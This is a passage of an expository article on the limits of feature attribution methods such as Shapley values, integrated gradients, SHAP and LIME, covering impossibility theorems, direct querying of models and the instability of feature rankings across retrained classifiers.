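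Interactions between words bring the problem back. Let $v$ be the target when only certain words are present, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and let $d = v(ab) - v(b)$ be the effect of deleting word $a$ from a two-word text. The Shapley value of $a$ is

$$\phi_a = \frac{v(a) + d}{2}$$

The target for $a$ alone can take any value without affecting $d$, so the Shapley value does not determine the effect of deleting the word. This is why a word scored 1/2 both when either of two words was enough ($v(a) = 1$, $d = 0$) and when both were necessary ($v(a) = 0$, $d = 1$).

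The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every rule fails for some model in the class, but not how often rules fail for models that people train. None of the experiments used language. Integrated gradients usually found the planted cues in LSTMs, so complete and linear scores can be informative about real text classifiers. But without such a test, a user has no guarantee that these scores are informative about a particular model.

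### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a name would change a label needs one extra run. Testing 50 replacement names takes 50 runs. The answers are exact for the inputs tested, though an unusual input can produce an unusual response.

For a continuous feature, nobody can test every value, so the guarantee depends on a limit $L$ on how fast the target can change. Suppose a feature either has no effect over a range of width $\delta$ or changes the target by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. A test with $n$ random values never reports an effect that isn't there, and Bilodeau and colleagues give its sensitivity as

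$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each random value has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so testing five values reveals it 92% of the time. If ten features vary together, the chance falls to $0.4^{10}$, and the paper estimates that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

The formula is too optimistic when the effect peaks at the edge of the range, because half of the region where a run would detect it falls outside the range. A sensitivity of 90% then requires 11 runs for one feature and about 22 million for ten. Deliberately testing the endpoints would catch this case, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore most practical for narrow questions.

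People can also deliberately build a model whose attributions hide a feature it uses. *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator*, a finance paper, notes this risk for both SHAP and LIME.

### Rankings that change after retraining

The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, concerns rankings of features across retrained models. It uses three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
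- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with scores that sum to a total.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models score some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores "San" above "Francisco" and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the words first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

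The paper acknowledges that this argument is almost trivial. It also verifies the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But the core theorem assumes the opposite orders, so the verification does not show that training produces them.

The paper's argument that training does produce them relies on collinearity, the tendency of features to rise and fall together. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and training treats all features alike, then every model has an equally likely counterpart in which the two features have swapped roles. Either order of their scores is then equally likely, unless the scores tie. The paper gives only an informal argument that ties almost never happen.

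Correlated features must also be about equally useful for their order to be unstable between retrained models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 switched order 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 switched only 2% of the time. In a set of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

Ranking flips can have serious consequences. In a simulation with 25 retrained lending models, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for their rejection depending on the model, even though each reason could still accurately describe the model that produced it.

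*Signal or noise?* (2026) found a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attributions from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper contrasts this result with implementation invariance, but that property applies only to networks with identical outputs, which similar accuracy does not guarantee.

For text, the theorem applies better to words that occur together than to near-synonyms. "Awful" and "dreadful" mean nearly the same thing, but a reviewer may use only one, so a classifier has to learn both. "San" and "Francisco" usually appear together, so a classifier can rely on either. In a test on newsgroup posts with 50 retrained models, the top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of posts. But only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%, and the least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of 0.37.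 So collinearity probably explains little of the instability in individual posts.

Redundant dimensions do not always make a ranking unstable. Fixed word vectors such as GloVe let researchers compare the same dimensions across retrained networks, and most of those networks relied more on dimension 31 than on its substitute, dimension 26. But if a whole language model is retrained from a new random start, dimension 31 of a hidden layer may have no counterpart in the new model, which would leave no common list of dimensions to rank.

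Correlated features can also lead people to misread a high score. Long reviews may contain more negative words whatever their verdict, so a classifier might adjust for length even if length doesn't predict the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls such features suppressor variables and criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods for giving them nonzero scores. It would be wrong to conclude from such a score that length predicts the label, but right to conclude that the model uses length.

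*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes averaging the scores of several retrained models, which leaves equally useful features roughly tied. For the two measures of cell size, the flip rate fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25. It reached zero with averages of 50, but the test had only 50 models, so there was probably just one such average to compare. These averages describe what a training procedure tends to produce. An auditor who has to explain one deployed model needs that model's own scores, even if retraining would change their order.
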